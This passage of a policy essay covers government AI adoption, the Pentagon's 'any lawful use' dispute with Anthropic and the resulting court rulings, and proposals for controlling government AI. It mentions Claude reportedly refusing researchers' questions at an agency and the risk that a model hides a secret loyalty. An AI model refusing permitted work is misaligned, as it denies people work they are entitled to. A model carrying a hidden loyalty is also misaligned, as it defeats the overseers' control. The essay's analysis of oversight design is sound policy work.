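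Some governments have announced changes that go further. The United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and revise its laws. That September, Albania's prime minister named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. The decree made him responsible for creating and running the system, which increased his formal control and left no human minister in the post who could resign.

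The American military has adopted AI quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a site offering Google's Gemini to about three million staff and contractors. Claude was already in classified systems. Adevărul's Romanian press report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera account that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

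That month the Pentagon also began to settle who decides what military AI may do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in AI contracts. Anthropic's contract barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", and the company refused to drop these limits. In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products.

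Hegseth's position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know that software won't stop in the middle of an operation. But the word "lawful" is a problem because it can cover uses that Congress hasn't yet decided whether to allow. American agencies can legally buy location records from data brokers, for example, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost everyone. The government would also be the first judge of whether its own orders were lawful.

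American courts have split over the case. In August a California judge struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that lives could depend on Claude doing what it was asked. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

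Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could be a risk even if the company had no access to it afterwards. The Pentagon might exclude a supplier that trains its model to refuse unlawful orders because the supplier can't prove the model will never refuse a lawful one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling could affect other American suppliers whose limits conflict with what the government wants.

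Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The courts are still a check, but the first of these rulings on the designations came almost six months after they were made.

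### What to decide before buying

Someone must have the authority to give government AI tasks, change its standing instructions and switch it off. If one office has all three powers, its head could secretly use the system for personal ends. A legislature could divide the powers so that, for example, a police chief could give the system tasks but only an independent body could change what it refuses to do. Dividing them would slow urgent changes, which is a bigger problem for an army than for a benefits office.

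Military law offers a possible standard for when government AI should refuse orders. American soldiers must generally assume that an order is lawful, but that assumption doesn't cover a plainly criminal one, such as an order to kill prisoners. An AI model could follow the same rule and report doubtful orders to an inspector or judge while continuing to work. Such a model would prevent fewer abuses than one that refused anything questionable, but it would answer much of the Pentagon's concern about reliability. Testers would still have to check that the model didn't have a secret loyalty, which current methods can't rule out.

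The number of posts that stay human matters, as well as which ones. In the earlier calculation, keeping 20 officials instead of five would cut the chance that everyone complies from 77% to 36%. The posts worth keeping human are those where a refusal could stop serious harm, such as ordering arrests, commanding armed units and certifying elections, even if AI could do the work better. As a precedent, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pentagon policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

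Legislatures and regulators need AI good enough to check the executive's work. The US House of Representatives announced in 2025 that up to 6,000 staff would get Microsoft's Copilot, so lawmakers are more likely to lack the experts, classified access and early models that agencies can get than an ordinary chatbot. For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several branches of government to share access to powerful AI.

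Finally, an overseer needs a record of who told the system to do what. The record is little use against an agency's own leaders if the agency can edit it or if nobody outside the agency reads it. But a complete record could expose an official who asked the AI whether an order was legal, so the law should limit who may search it and why.

If legislators leave these questions open, purchasing officers and suppliers will answer them in contracts. The lead times below are rough estimates.

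| Decision | What procurement does by default | What a legislature could require | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands the AI | The buying agency controls accounts and settings | Separate officials to instruct, alter and inspect it | About a year for new contracts; longer for systems in use |
| Unlawful orders | The supplier's training and a phrase such as "any lawful use" settle the matter | Refusal of clearly unlawful orders, and reports to an outsider | Two to three years, including tests |
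| Posts that stay human | Managers cut posts wherever AI saves most money | A list of protected posts, with enough staff to do the work | A year to pass; five or more to replace lost experience |
| AI for legislatures and regulators | The executive buys first and has more money | Access to the same models, and experts to use them | One to three years |
| Logs | The agency keeps whatever the software happens to record | Records the agency can't alter, with an outside reader | Under a year if the first contract includes them; nobody can recover what a system never recorded |
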